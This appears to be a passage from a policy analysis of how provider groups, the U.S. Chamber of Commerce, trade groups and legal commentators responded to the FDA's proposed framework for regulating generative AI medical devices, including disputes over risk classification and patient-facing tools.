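Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This extends the AMA's argument about liability for AI in general. The AMA has also called for oversight in proportion to risk.

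Business groups are more worried about unclear or excessive requirements. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce draws on the views of device makers, model developers and health systems, and supports the two measures of risk. But it says manufacturers and FDA reviewers could classify the same product differently because the line between informing and directing is unclear, so it asks for objective criteria with worked examples. It also wants requirements to rise gradually with risk, since a sharp boundary would encourage companies to design products that fall just on the less strict side.

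The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care. In practice the difference may be small, because the FDA's proposed tests already include both.

The disagreement over products for patients matters more. The FDA suggests that these products may carry higher risk because patients cannot check the output. The Chamber opposes any presumption of higher risk and would look instead at what happens between the output and the clinical decision. A tool that prepares questions for a future appointment is safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. But the Oxford participants had trouble telling good advice from bad, which supports the FDA's reasoning when no clinician sees the answer before the patient acts on it.

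Manufacturers and doctors had already disagreed over how the FDA should regulate generative AI. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, a trade group for device manufacturers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval.

Lawyers and consultants have pointed out gaps in the paper. Lenz says it does not explain how a manufacturer should define acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary, which should come before choosing tests. Covington notes that it does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require, or which products count as medical devices. Until the FDA settles that last point, a chatbot that advises patients on emergencies may not have to meet any of these standards. Covington expects formal policy could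 take months or years, as it did after the FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.
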